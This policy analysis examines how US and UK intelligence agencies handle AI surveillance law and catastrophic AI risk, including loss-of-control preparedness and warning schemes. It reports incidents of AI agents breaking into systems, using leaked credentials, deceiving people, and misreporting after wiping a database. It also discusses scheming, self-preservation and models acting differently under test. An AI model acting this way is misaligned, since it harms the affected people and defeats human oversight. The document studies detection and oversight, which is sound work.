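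Surveillance has continued despite the law's lapse because existing court orders remain valid until 17 March 2027. Clayton told Congress in November that the lapse had not substantially reduced the number of foreign communications collected. He wanted a renewal soon in case internet companies began refusing to cooperate. Mother Jones' *Privacy advocates push Dems to do something about warrantless surveillance* (2026) reports that Clayton, Ratcliffe and Attorney General Todd Blanche wrote in a joint letter that Trump had asked them to get the law extended now. Democrats take control of Congress in January and would probably insist on stronger warrant rules.

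As of late November, Congress had not renewed it. Senator Warner thought Congress could do so this year only by attaching it to a larger bill. The advocacy groups opposed that, because legislators who want a warrant requirement would then have to vote against something like the whole defence budget to get one.

A dispute about software shows how AI could strain these rules. *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, a critical commentary in Homeland Security News Wire, summarises press reports about a secret ruling by the court that supervises the programme. According to those reports, the court criticised the government for using filter tools to find Americans' messages without recording this as a search. FBI Director Kash Patel has said that more than 99 per cent of the bureau's searches follow the rules, but that figure cannot include any searches that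 officials did not log.

The reports do not say that the filters used AI. A model that scanned every message and gave an analyst the twenty most suspicious would make the same problem worse, because the list could include Americans whose names nobody had typed in. If only typed queries count as searches, the rules would leave out much of what the software does. Legislators have spent most of 2026 arguing about who approves a search, but the definition of a search may matter as much.

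### Bought data and other limits

Warrant rules also do little about data that agencies buy. Data brokers collect records such as people's locations from apps and other commercial sources, and Mother Jones reports that the government may legally buy them without a warrant. Don Bell of the Project on Government Oversight compares this to a police officer paying a landlord to get into a tenant's flat. ODNI adopted a policy in 2024 telling intelligence agencies to take extra care with sensitive purchased data, but ODNI can also change that policy. The advocacy groups want Congress to close the gap by law.

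In the framework that accompanied Biden's 2024 memorandum, his officials prohibited agencies from using AI to track people solely because they had exercised constitutional rights, such as free speech. They also required a clear warning to readers on any intelligence report based only on AI output, a rule directly relevant to the CIA's experiment of April 2026. Like the memorandum, the framework may no longer be binding, and it never had the force of an act of Congress.

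Britain regulates the bulk collection and storage of data more openly. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, a minister and then an independent judicial commissioner must approve a warrant for GCHQ, MI5 or MI6 to acquire data in bulk. Parliament loosened the rules in 2024 for datasets in which people have little or no reasonable expectation of privacy. This makes it easier to keep and analyse public or widely available data, which is also useful for training AI. Approval of this kind mostly controls what data an agency may hold, and is a weaker check on how thoroughly software examines the data it already has.

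The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent US watchdog with access to secret material, examines counterterrorism programmes. In 2023 a majority of its members recommended requiring court approval for searches for Americans in data collected under Section 702. In January 2025 Trump removed the three Democratic members, leaving one member. Without a quorum, the board cannot issue reports or recommendations in its own name. The loss matters more as agencies use more AI, because outsiders have no way to find out why an agency's model flags particular people.

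### Has surveillance crowded out safety work?

No public evidence shows that agencies would have done more about catastrophic AI risk if they had spent less on surveillance. Some critics suspect that agencies neglect the dangers of AI because they are busy using it to watch people, but showing this would require such evidence. Examples might be a testing team that lost its staff to a surveillance project, or an assessment that officials delayed because analysts were working on something else.

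The relevant budgets are secret, so they cannot show how agencies weigh AI security against surveillance and their own use of AI. The few public figures suggest that adoption gets more money than testing. One Pentagon office's agreement with a single supplier, Anthropic, was worth up to $100 million a year, ten times what Congress allowed CAISI's predecessor for 2024. But the Pentagon bought Claude for many purposes besides surveillance, so the comparison is better evidence about the military's demand for AI than about spying.

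Official instructions also require the Pentagon's suppliers to give the military more freedom to use AI, while leaving tests of a model's dangers voluntary. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to include an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services, in a memorandum that contrasted "utopian idealism" with "hard-nosed realism". Five months later Trump told the NSA to test frontier models for hacking ability, but let developers decide whether to take part.

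The record on posts is more mixed. Ratcliffe announced new structures for buying and using technology but mentioned no unit that studies the risks of AI. MI5 has opened a centre to assess threats from AI, and the NSA has had its AI Security Center since 2023. The clearest loss of capacity was at ODNI, where Gabbard closed the group that had written about runaway AI. Nothing suggests that the money went to surveillance.

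Surveillance competes for the attention of senior officials. Clayton has to deliver the Super Intelligence Force's report by mid-February 2027, and the court orders that allow Section 702 collection to continue expire about a month later. He has pressed for the law's renewal in a letter to Congress and at a hearing. He can do both jobs, but Congress will probably ask him more often about Section 702 because it has a fixed legal deadline. On the whole, the evidence supports the claim that American agencies have had clearer targets and firmer orders for using AI than for addressing its dangers, which is a weaker claim than the critics make.

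Defenders of rapid adoption can reply that an agency has to use AI to understand it. Ratcliffe came close to this argument in June, when he said that more officers would have to become as comfortable with lines of code as with handling human sources. But he was talking about collecting intelligence and beating adversaries, and did not claim that familiarity with code would help the CIA judge the risks of AI. Ellis's analysts support the argument better, because people who try to validate a model's conclusions every day will learn how it goes wrong.

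This expertise is limited, because an analyst who corrects a model's translations learns about its mistakes but not about how it would behave with more freedom, or whether it would hide its abilities from a tester. Finding that out takes deliberate experiments like those AISI runs. An agency that depends on AI for its daily work also has a reason to play down the dangers. Banks have a similar problem with traders, who understand the products best but are poor judges of the bank's risks, so they keep a separate risk department. The nearest equivalent in the American government is the TRAINS task force, which brings the NSA together with civilian testers and could pass on what the agencies learn from their own failures.

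## Outside studies of warning and preparedness

Governments sometimes pay outsiders to study catastrophic AI risk, and independent researchers have designed warning systems that agencies could adopt. A commissioned study is evidence that some official thought the question worth funding, but it does not show that anyone in government accepted its findings. The independent research covers in more detail what an agency would have to see, and how early, to give strategic warning.

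### The Gladstone report

The US State Department commissioned one of the earliest such studies in late 2022, around the time ChatGPT appeared. Its weapons nonproliferation bureau paid Gladstone AI, a small American company, $250,000 to assess the dangers of advanced AI and propose a plan. The company interviewed more than 200 people in government, AI laboratories and research, and published its report in March 2024. The report warned that AI used as a weapon, or AI that escapes control, could in the worst case threaten human survival. It mainly recommended a legal limit on the computing power used to train a model and a new federal agency to enforce it.

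The most widely repeated numbers came from a few staff at leading laboratories. Gladstone had privately asked them to estimate the chance that an AI incident in 2024 could have global and irreversible effects. Their answers ranged from 4 to 20 per cent. The company cautioned that these estimates were informal and probably biased.

These estimates are poor evidence. The respondents were few and anonymous, and those who agreed to talk may have been more worried than their colleagues. The estimates also cover any incident that "could" have irreversible effects, which is a much lower bar than actually having them. No such catastrophe happened in 2024, but this hardly tests the estimates, because even the person who said 20 per cent expected the year to pass safely. That forecast has a good Brier score of 0.04, and the 4 per cent forecast has a score of 0.0016.

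The State Department said the report did not represent its views. The government has since moved away from regulation, and Trump's June 2026 order leaves even model testing voluntary. The bureau that paid for the study is separate from the department's intelligence bureau, so the contract shows early concern among officials who work on weapons but offers little evidence of what intelligence analysts thought.

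### The law on global catastrophe

In December 2022 Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act. It requires the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of FEMA, the federal disaster agency, to coordinate an assessment of threats that could set back civilisation worldwide or wipe out humanity. The law includes "intentional or accidental threats" from emerging technologies, which covers both misuse and loss of control, though its list of examples does not mention AI.

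The U.S. Code lists the officials whom the two leaders must consult, including the president's national security adviser, the FBI director, the defence secretary and the director of the Geological Survey, but not the DNI. Congress has also published a version of the bill, later struck out by senators, that would have put both the DNI and the head of the National Intelligence Council on a committee on catastrophic risk. The Secretary may still invite "other stakeholders", so the intelligence agencies can take part at the Secretary's discretion.

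The Department of Homeland Security assigned the analysis to a research centre that the RAND Corporation runs for it. In *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024) summarised the research on AI, asteroids and comets, climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and supervolcanoes. For each, they asked how likely a catastrophe was, how bad it would be, how good the evidence was, and whether the risk would change over the next decade.

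The evidence on AI was among the weakest for the six risks. Willis and colleagues found little empirical evidence and little rigorous modelling. They called the likelihood of catastrophe "deeply uncertain" and gave no number. Their evidence on the probability of nuclear war was not much better, since published estimates for this century range from negligible to more than 80 per cent. By contrast, geologists can infer from old deposits that a supervolcano erupts about once every 15,000 years, and astronomers estimate that an asteroid about three kilometres across hits the Earth about once every ten million years.

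They expected AI to worsen existing dangers such as nuclear war and pandemics, which supports part of Klippenstein's argument that AI magnifies old threats. But they also wrote that AI could destabilise governments, economies and infrastructure, and might lead to "human disempowerment". The 2025 threat assessment by the department that paid for this work lists only dangers that start with a hostile person, possibly because it covers a shorter period.

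Willis and colleagues suggested ways to prevent an AI catastrophe, including pausing development until safety protocols exist and being able to roll back a system that misbehaves. But they wrote that the response and recovery category was "not applicable" to AI because nobody knew what path a disaster would take. For supervolcanoes, by contrast, they recommended coordinating observations and warnings.

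They advised governments to develop plans once adequate evidence supports a risk assessment. This is sensible for asteroids, which astronomers can track for decades. For AI, it could mean that governments don't plan until an accident provides the evidence. Their separate advice to adapt planning to uncertainties that research cannot resolve fits AI better.

The law's reporting schedule is too slow for AI risk. The first report to Congress was due in December 2023, and the next is due ten years later. AISI had to revise its estimate of AI's cyber progress within three months.

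### Could AI kill everyone?

In the 2025 study *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Michael Vermeer and two colleagues at RAND examined what it would take for AI to kill every human being through nuclear war, engineered disease, or deliberate changes to the climate. They did not try to estimate the probability of extinction.

The researchers found that human extinction would be very hard to cause because people live in so many places. A disease that killed 99.99 per cent of eight billion people would still leave 800,000 alive. The researchers could not show that AI could cause extinction by any of the routes they examined, but they could not rule it out either. An AI system would need to aim for extinction, control important physical systems, be able to persuade or deceive people into helping it, and keep running without human maintenance.

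This result is more useful to an intelligence agency than a percentage would be, because analysts can watch for some of these conditions. Factories and power stations that run without people, for example, would be visible long before they could sustain an AI system without human help. The study is much less reassuring about catastrophes short of extinction, such as a disease that killed one per cent of humanity, or 80 million people, because an AI system would not need all four conditions to cause one.

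### Preparing for loss of control

Willis and colleagues had not covered emergency response to AI, and a RAND team in Europe tried to fill that gap the following year. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) examined how governments and developers would detect an AI system that had escaped oversight, decide that it was an emergency, and contain it. RAND's summary does not name a client, but the House of Lords Library reported that British ministers had commissioned a study of emergency preparedness, and this one fits the description.

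The researchers found problems at every stage. Governments and companies had no agreed list of warning signs. Detection depended mostly on developers' own tests and monitoring, with little independent checking, and a model may behave differently when it is being tested. There was no clear threshold for declaring an emergency. Firewalls and other ordinary cyber defences would be necessary but might not be enough, particularly if a system had gained control of many computers before anyone noticed.

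The incidents of 2026 support the concern about detection, since OpenAI was slow to notice what its own agents had done. Somani and colleagues had advised governments to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents, and Australia's reviewers recommended much the same after the Medicare break-in. The similarity may be a coincidence, because mandatory reporting is a common remedy in other industries. RAND's summary lists tasks for developers, governments and AI security institutes, but none specifically for intelligence agencies.

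Most research still concentrates on preventing loss of control. Gruetzemacher (2026) argues in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* that governments also need plans for what to do after control is lost, and that these plans should depend on whether regaining it would be extremely costly or impossible. If it would be impossible, nobody could improvise a response, so governments would have to invest beforehand in making infrastructure harder for an AI system to attack.

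Researchers have also rehearsed the decisions that officials would face. RAND's Day After AGI exercises simulate a meeting of the senior US officials who advise the president on national security. The participants must respond to a crisis that also indicates how far AI has advanced. The exercises can reveal that nobody knows which agency should speak first, but they cannot show how likely the crisis is.

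China's National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes, cyberattacks and epidemics, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025). The paper describes this as a sign that Chinese authorities are seriously considering AI catastrophes. The list is evidence of awareness, but a government can add an item to an emergency plan without doing much about it, and "AI security" could cover anything from a data leak to a system that nobody can stop.

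### Indications and warning for AI

During the Cold War, American analysts watched for signs that an enemy was preparing to attack, such as troop movements and stockpiles of equipment. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), released in February 2026 by the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, proposed a similar watch for signs that people are losing control of AI. Kelly knew how agencies use such methods because he had been an FBI agent and a senior cybersecurity official at the White House. The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation gave a grant for the work, which included four closed meetings with AI companies, safety researchers and policy experts, interviews with specialists, and two crisis exercises.

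One paper distinguishes an indicator, which is a behaviour to watch for, from an indication, which is evidence that the behaviour has occurred. Its seven indicators are scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, unauthorised resource acquisition, goal misgeneralisation and drift. Goal misgeneralisation means that a system learned the wrong goal in training. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a game level. When they moved the coin to the middle, the agent ignored it and kept going right. Drift means that a model's safe behaviour gradually weakens after release.

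Analysts would combine the indications into one of six levels, which resemble Britain's terrorism threat levels.

| Level | Name | What analysts would have seen |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | No indications anywhere |
| 1 | Low | Indications only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Medium | Isolated incidents in real use, or several studies that point to the same indicator |
| 3 | High | A consistent pattern across different uses, two or more indicators together, or growing frequency and sophistication |
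| 4 | Severe | Widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment and measurable harm, or systems that actively undermine safety mechanisms |
| 5 | Emergency | Controls and corrections that no longer work, with harm on a large scale, or a system pursuing its own aims with effects spreading through infrastructure |

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues do not say which level applied when they wrote, and they do not trace an indicator through to an alert. The incidents of 2026 make it possible to do this for unauthorised resource acquisition, in which a system obtains access, tools or data beyond what its operators allowed. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues suggest looking for unexpected network connections, unusual requests for permission, and attempts to copy data out.

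1. A tester sees an agent in a closed environment use a password that nobody gave it. This is Level 1.
2. In June an agent is refused data by the Medicare portal and breaks in. One incident on a real system supports Level 2.
3. Over the summer other agents use login details found online to get census data, and try to hack the Education Department's website. The same behaviour now appears in different tasks, which supports Level 3.
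4. The analyst issues an alert that gives the new level, the evidence and the gaps in it. Officials then carry out whatever they have agreed to do at Level 3, such as demanding records from the developer.

In reality, the information arrived too late for this. Australia's signals agency learned of the Medicare break-in only in September, and by then other agents had already provided the grounds for Level 3. The scheme also lacks its last step, because its designers left specific countermeasures to later publications and did not say which organisation should run the monitoring.

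The levels would also need sharper rules. Levels 1 and 2 differ by whether an incident happened in a test or in real use, but the attack on Hugging Face fits both, since agents in a test broke into a real company. It is also unclear how much of the Level 4 description a case has to meet. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues report that the coding agent that wiped a production database in 2025 also created more than 4,000 fake user records and wrongly claimed that nobody could restore the data. They see three indicators in this case, along with concealment and obvious harm. An analyst could call that Level 4, although Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe the incident as isolated and quickly contained.

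Some of the indicators may be too common to serve as warnings. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues count insecure code from AI coding assistants as a case of goal misgeneralisation, and cite a study that found vulnerabilities in about 12 per cent of more than 7,700 AI-generated files. Human programmers write insecure code too, so analysts would find it whether or not the danger had grown.

The scheme borrows from the Cold War, when analysts knew from past wars that armies move fuel and troops before they attack. But nobody has seen a catastrophic loss of control of AI, so nobody knows which behaviours come before one, how many false alarms to expect, or whether the scheme's levels would occur in order. The scheme is still a reasonable way to organise evidence, and analysts could revise it as they learn which signs matter.

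### What an agency could see without company data

The table below compares the seven indicators by what an intelligence agency could probably learn if AI companies told it nothing.

| Indicator | Where the evidence would be | Visible from outside? |
|---|---|---|
| Scheming | The model's reasoning records and behaviour inside the company | Hardly at all |
| Manipulation | Conversations with users or company staff | Only if victims complain |
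| Deception | Differences between tests and ordinary use | Partly, by testing public models |
| Self-preservation | Attempts to prevent shutdown or copy the model elsewhere | Rarely, unless the copying leaves traces on a network |
| Unauthorised resource acquisition | Break-ins and strange traffic at other organisations | Yes, but hard to trace to an AI system |
| Goal misgeneralisation | Failures in unfamiliar situations | Partly, by testing public models |
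| Drift | Changes in behaviour over time | Partly, by repeating the same tests |

An agency has the best chance of detecting unauthorised resource acquisition, because it leaves records on other people's computers. Even then, the agency would see an intrusion without knowing its purpose or whether a person was behind it. Testing helps with models on sale to the public, but companies use their newest systems internally for weeks or months before release. A signals agency might learn more about a Chinese laboratory than an American one, because it may lawfully intercept the Chinese laboratory's messages.

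Companies will therefore have to supply most of the evidence. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, warned in November 2025 that voluntary sharing already faced obstacles and would probably prove insufficient as laboratories had more to lose from openness. The government must also be ready to receive the information. The Federation of American Scientists' *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security*, written while Biden's main AI order was still in force, identifies the lack of clear channels for reporting new capabilities as a gap. Without such channels, a company's message may go to a public inbox, as OpenAI's did at Services Australia.

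### Easterly's proposal

Jen Easterly, who led the US cyber defence agency CISA from 2021 to 2025, proposed a more direct solution on 25 August 2026. Her article, which appeared in the Oman Observer as *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* (2026), compared recent AI incidents to the scattered intelligence that agencies held before the September 11 attacks. She cited the attack on Hugging Face and an Anthropic agent that invented identities to trick a person into running malicious code. She wrote that both incidents are easy to dismiss because neither did consequential harm.

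Easterly wants the government to convene a weekly AI risks council of technical leaders from the AI laboratories and top intelligence and security officials. They would examine incidents, near misses and new capabilities, including intelligence about China. They would then ask what could be "the most dangerous plausible story" behind the signals, and what to do if it were true. Each meeting would produce a classified assessment with the evidence for and against each scenario, the main gaps in knowledge and practical steps to reduce the danger. The assessment would go to one senior White House official with the power to order more testing, convene an emergency response or alert the president. She thinks none of this needs a new law or agency.

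Easterly's model is the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, through which CISA shared threat information with technology companies while she led the agency. She concedes that it was imperfect, and says it lacked a regular rhythm and someone obliged to act on the results. Her proposed council would have little point if one already existed, which suggests that in August 2026 nobody was regularly combining company reports and secret intelligence about AI for one accountable official. She left office in early 2025 and may not have known of newer secret arrangements, but she knew the earlier ones well.

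The bodies that might have done the job had also lost staff. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, reports that the Trump administration had cut CISA's staff by a third and forced out nearly all its senior career officials. The Office of the National Cyber Director reportedly led the drafting of the June order. Horizon Launchpad's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?* describes the office as having a few dozen staff and losing some of those who worked on AI. ODNI had shrunk as well.

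Her comparison with September 11 has a weakness, which she partly acknowledges. Warnings look clear afterwards because people know which ones came true and forget the many that did not. A council that looks for the most dangerous story every week could easily raise so many alarms that its reader learns to ignore them. The requirement to include evidence against each scenario would help.

The council would also blur roles that American intelligence tries to keep apart, since the same document would assess the dangers and recommend what to do about them. The laboratories' representatives would judge incidents at their own companies and hear about their competitors' problems. Easterly answers that rivals have cooperated on security before when the government brought them together for a clear purpose. It would probably be safer to let the companies supply and explain the evidence and leave the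 final judgement to the analysts.

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force less than six weeks after the article appeared. The force has some of what Easterly asked for: the DNI is in charge, it has access to the president, and there are plans for a system through which laboratories can report incidents. But its main public task is a single report, and its leaders have not announced a regular classified assessment of warning signs. MI5's AI Threat Assessment Centre comes closer to that part of the proposal. Separately, Cybersecurity Dive reports that, according to a CISA official, the Trump administration is making progress on a centre where AI companies and the government can share warnings about cyber threats.

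## How far secret assessments can be judged from outside

An intelligence agency controls most of what the public learns about its assessments. The statements, leaks, budgets and laws that outsiders see are a selected sample, because officials decide what to release partly based on its contents. To learn anything from a public statement, an outsider has to ask whether the agency would have said the same thing if it had believed something else.

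When a government testing centre stops publishing, outsiders have less evidence about AI risk, but the lack of reports doesn't show that newer models are safer. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department's testing centre, formerly CAISI and now called CAISSI, has stopped publishing its research. Two former officials told the news agency that the centre's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that officials could alter or mute the centre's findings to please the AI industry, while others think closer ties to the president might bring it more money. Congress began asking in August why publication had stopped.

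### Reasons to say less, and reasons to say more

Agencies often say less than they know to protect their sources. If the NSA learned from an intercepted message that a Chinese laboratory had lost control of a model, the laboratory would learn from an announcement that someone was reading its messages. For diplomatic reasons, American officials might also prefer to raise such an incident privately through the new channel with China. Officials may also worry about causing alarm, as McCallum did in 2025. A published estimate of even a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe would probably dominate the news for weeks.

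Money and policy can push in the opposite direction. The House intelligence committee has approved a bill that would greatly increase funding for agencies' access to frontier models and expand the NSA's AI Security Center, according to ExecutiveGov's *House FY2027 Intelligence Authorization Act Focuses on AI, Oversight and OSINT*. An agency that wants this funding has a reason to describe AI as powerful and rivals as close behind.

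Ratcliffe's comparison of frontier models with nuclear weapons may also have served the administration's policy. According to a Vietnamese account, Báo Hà Tĩnh's *Giám đốc CIA ví AI tiên tiến như “vũ khí hạt nhân”*, AFP took his speech as support for the administration's tough line on the release of advanced models. The government had restricted foreign access to Anthropic's models that month. It had also asked OpenAI to limit its newest model to approved partners, and the company had complied.

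Politicians release some official judgements to make a case. LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules* reports that Prime Minister Andy Burnham read MPs parts of a letter from AISI in November 2026. The institute believed, though with great uncertainty, that AI's capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. The letter does not reveal what MI5 or GCHQ thinks. Burnham also said that the NCSC had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks that month than in the previous six months combined. LBC quotes no totals, so readers cannot tell how many reports there were.

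Second-hand fragments are even harder to interpret. At a hearing on 11 June 2026, Senator Warner said that General Joshua Rudd, head of the military's Cyber Command, had told him that Anthropic's Mythos model broke into almost all of "our classified systems" within hours. Social media users presented this as a confirmed breach of the NSA. According to Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI*, the NSA had reportedly used Mythos to test its own networks. Shashank Joshi, who had quoted Warner in the Economist, warned against reading the remark literally, saying the result surely depended on other tools and very particular conditions.

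If that account is right, the NSA had alarming evidence about misuse only days after Trump ordered it to develop its benchmark. But the public does not know what access Mythos had at the start, whether anyone tried to stop it, or what "almost all" covered. The remark also helped Warner's case for compulsory testing of models before release.

Officials' private opinions can be useful, but they are not agency judgements. *Dozens of current, former officials see at least a 10% chance* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a survey in which dozens of current and former officials put the chance of humans losing control of AI at 10 per cent or more. Nearly half the respondents work or have worked for the Defense Department. People who worry about AI may have been more willing to answer, and an agency's agreed assessment could be far more or less pessimistic than its staff. But the survey is strong evidence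 that the idea of losing control of AI is known inside government.

### A worked example with Bayes' rule

Suppose an outsider wants to know whether an agency has a serious classified assessment of loss of control, meaning a written judgement by its analysts of how likely it is and how much harm it could do. Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a piece of evidence E should change the outsider's opinion about whether the assessment, A, exists:

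P(A given E) = P(E given A) × P(A) / [P(E given A) × P(A) + P(E given not A) × P(not A)]

All the probabilities in this example are invented to illustrate the method. The outsider starts at 50 per cent and first considers a secretive agency that has said nothing in public. Such silence has a probability of 0.80 if the assessment exists and 0.95 if it does not:

(0.80 × 0.50) / (0.80 × 0.50 + 0.95 × 0.50) ≈ 0.46

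Silence lowers the figure only to about 46 per cent, because the agency would probably have kept quiet in either case.

A more open service, whose head gives a public speech every year, requires separate estimates. Suppose a warning like McCallum's has a probability of 0.30 if the assessment exists and 0.10 if it does not. Hearing the warning then raises an outsider's probability that the assessment exists from 50 to 75 per cent. The result depends heavily on the 0.10, the chance that a chief would give the warning with no serious assessment behind it.

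| Evidence | Probability if the assessment exists | Probability if it does not | 50% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence from a secretive agency | 0.80 | 0.95 | 46% |
| A public warning like McCallum's | 0.30 | 0.10 | 75% |
| The same warning from a chief who might well speak anyway | 0.30 | 0.25 | 55% |
| The same warning from a chief who is just as likely to speak either way | 0.30 | 0.30 | 50% |

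A chief might speak about loss of control without a paper from his analysts. AI companies, campaigners and AISI had been discussing the subject for years by October 2025, so McCallum could have picked up the idea that way. But it exposed him to ridicule, as he acknowledged in his remark about Hollywood films, and he could easily have left it out. A figure between 55 and 75 per cent seems fair for that speech.

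His second warning, in 2026, should count for less than the first. If the two speeches were independent, the second would raise the figure from 75 to 90 per cent, but a chief who has raised a subject once is likely to return to it even if his analysts have written nothing new. The new assessment centre is better evidence, provided loss of control is part of its work.

The result also depends on the initial estimate. Using the 0.30 and 0.10 figures, someone who began at 20 per cent would reach 43 per cent after the warning, while someone who began at 80 per cent would reach 92 per cent. Two reasonable people can therefore hear the same speech and still disagree about what the agency has done.

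Evidence can be rare and still be very informative. Suppose that a budget line for estimating the risk of losing control of AI would become public with a probability of 0.10 if a secret assessment of that risk existed and 0.005 if it did not. Finding such a budget line would raise an estimated 50 per cent chance that the assessment exists to about 95 per cent, because the increase depends on the ratio between the two probabilities, which is 20 to 1.

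None of these calculations shows what the assessment contains. Analysts might have studied loss of control carefully and concluded that it is unlikely, or they might have reached an alarming conclusion that is wrong.

### Three cases that later came to light

In October 2002 the National Intelligence Council judged with high confidence that Iraq was continuing its banned weapons programmes. It had produced the secret estimate in about three weeks, after senators asked for it. The public version released that month left out important doubts, including the State Department intelligence bureau's dissent about a revived nuclear programme. Outsiders could also follow the work of the United Nations inspectors, who returned to Iraq in November and had found no stockpiles by March 2003, when the war began.

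American investigators reported in 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its chemical weapons stockpile in 1991 and had not restarted its nuclear programme. The Senate intelligence committee found that most of the main judgements in the 2002 estimate overstated the underlying intelligence or had no support in it. Someone using Bayes' rule in 2002 would have correctly concluded that a serious classified assessment existed, but could still have been badly misled about Iraq. The public version also stated its judgements with more certainty than the secret one, so outsiders can't assume that a published warning understates the classified assessment behind it.

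The Soviet biological weapons programme shows the opposite error. The Soviet Union signed a treaty banning such weapons in 1972, then expanded its programme through Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian drug developer. In 1979 anthrax killed at least 60 people in Sverdlovsk. The United States said publicly that it suspected a leak from a military laboratory, but Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some respected American scientists found that explanation plausible.

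Western agencies suspected that a Soviet biological weapons programme existed but greatly underestimated its size. They learned its scale only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989. The programme had employed tens of thousands of people. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the military had caused the Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak. An outsider in 1985 who assumed that the agencies knew the full extent of the danger would have been wrong.

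As with Biopreparat, most of the important evidence about frontier AI is inside organisations whose ordinary work looks harmless from outside. If an agency has no source in a laboratory, and the laboratory has no duty to report, the agency may have no secret knowledge for outsiders to guess at. But unlike Biopreparat, AI companies sell their models to the public and publish some of their failures.

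American intelligence agencies published warnings about pandemics before 2020. In 2008 the National Intelligence Council described how a new and highly contagious respiratory disease might spread worldwide, and suggested China or Southeast Asia as a likely starting point. In January 2019 the DNI warned in an annual assessment that the United States and the world remained vulnerable to an outbreak that could kill enormous numbers of people and damage the global economy.

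Much of the weak response was public as well. The White House had broken up its separate office for global health security in 2018, and the government had not fully replaced the protective masks it used in the 2009 influenza pandemic. An official exercise in 2019, about an imagined influenza from China, revealed confusion over which agency was in charge, though most people learned of this only after Covid-19 arrived. In 2022 Democrats on the House intelligence committee concluded that intelligence agencies had been slow to redirect their collection towards the new disease. In this case an outsider could have judged fairly well from public sources that the government was well aware of the risk but poorly prepared for it.

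The pandemic case is the closest match for the public record on loss of control, where officials have named the danger but most of their concrete work concerns other things. The comparison is imperfect because doctors had centuries of experience with epidemics and could estimate how often they occur.

These cases overrepresent intelligence failures, because inquiries and historians give failures the most attention. In the months before February 2022, American and British agencies correctly and publicly warned of a Russian invasion of Ukraine, while many outside experts doubted it would happen. The agencies' record gives outsiders no simple rule for deciding whether to trust a warning about AI.

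### Who can look behind the secrecy

American law requires the intelligence agencies to keep the Senate and House intelligence committees "fully and currently informed". The committees can ask to see classified assessments and question the people who wrote them, and they usually negotiate with the agencies over what to publish. If the president objects to a disclosure the Senate committee wants to make, the full Senate can decide the matter.

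Their AI work in 2026 has mostly concerned the agencies' own use of AI and competition with other countries. On 21 May the Senate committee voted 14 to 3 for a bill that would expand oversight of how the agencies use AI. In JNS's *Senate panel advances Intelligence Authorization Act*, Warner says the aim is to keep the country safe "without creating unexpected vulnerabilities". According to IANS's *Ukraine intelligence support stays in focus in US Senate bill*, the bill would also require the DNI to assess a foreign country before the government approves exports of advanced AI to it or signs an AI agreement with it. The assessment would cover the country's export controls, its ties to China and Russia, and the risk that it would pass technology on.

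The House committee's bill addresses the dangers of AI itself somewhat more directly, because it would improve how the government shares information about AI threats, safety and security. It would also forbid agencies to conceal financial information from the committees, which might help members learn how many people work on AI risk. Press accounts of the two bills mention no requirement for an estimate of loss of control over AI.

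The House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence has already published a broad review of the agencies' performance. In August 2026 members of both parties released its *Review of the 9/11 Commission Report* (2026), an unclassified study of 25 years of reform. The opening letter lists the threats that agencies must detect as terrorists, hostile states, cyber attackers and international criminals, all of them human adversaries. A similar review of AI could establish whether the National Intelligence Council has ever estimated the risk of losing control of the technology, without revealing the estimate or its sources.

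Legislators on other committees often have to rely on the news. The Senate Commerce Committee (2026) published the November letter in which Senators Cantwell and Rounds urged Clayton, the head of US intelligence, to start a national defence effort. They cited the flaws in PHP, unauthorised AI agents in bank customers' accounts, data breaches in Japan, and a Chinese model that tried to connect to a server in China during a test, though they acknowledged that the test did not prove deliberate malice. They asked Clayton to bring together AI developers, infrastructure operators and civilian agencies, but did not name any intelligence agency. They had also written to him in October asking for a national strategy on AI safety and cyber defence, according to *US senators warn White House that AI-enabled cyber threats are outpacing defences*.

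Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee (ISC), which has nine members drawn from both houses of Parliament, can see highly classified material. Its *Annual Report 2023–2025* (2025) explains how it publishes its findings. The agencies check the facts and may ask the committee to remove passages that would damage their work. If the committee refuses, the head of the agency may have to argue the case in person. The prime minister then has to confirm that nothing harmful remains before Parliament receives the report. Three asterisks mark each deletion, so readers can see where text is missing.

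Some ISC reports never reach the public in any form. The committee began an inquiry into the agencies' use of cloud computing in May 2021. Prime Minister Starmer (2026) told Parliament in *Intelligence and Security Committee* that he had received the committee's closed report in January 2026 and that the government had sent a closed response in March. Outsiders know that both documents exist but not what they contain. The same could happen with an inquiry into AI.

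A published inquiry might come too late to help. The ISC started work on China in March 2019 and published its report in July 2023. If an inquiry into AI began in December 2026 and took as long, its report would appear in about April 2031. The committee blames the agencies and the government for much of the time it spent on another inquiry, into international partnerships.

The China report shows what such an inquiry can find. The ISC discovered that, until recently, the agencies had not recognised that countering Chinese interference in Britain was their responsibility. An outsider might suspect a similar gap over AI that escapes human control, because no foreign spy is behind it. The committee is well placed to check, since its witnesses include McCallum and GCHQ's director.

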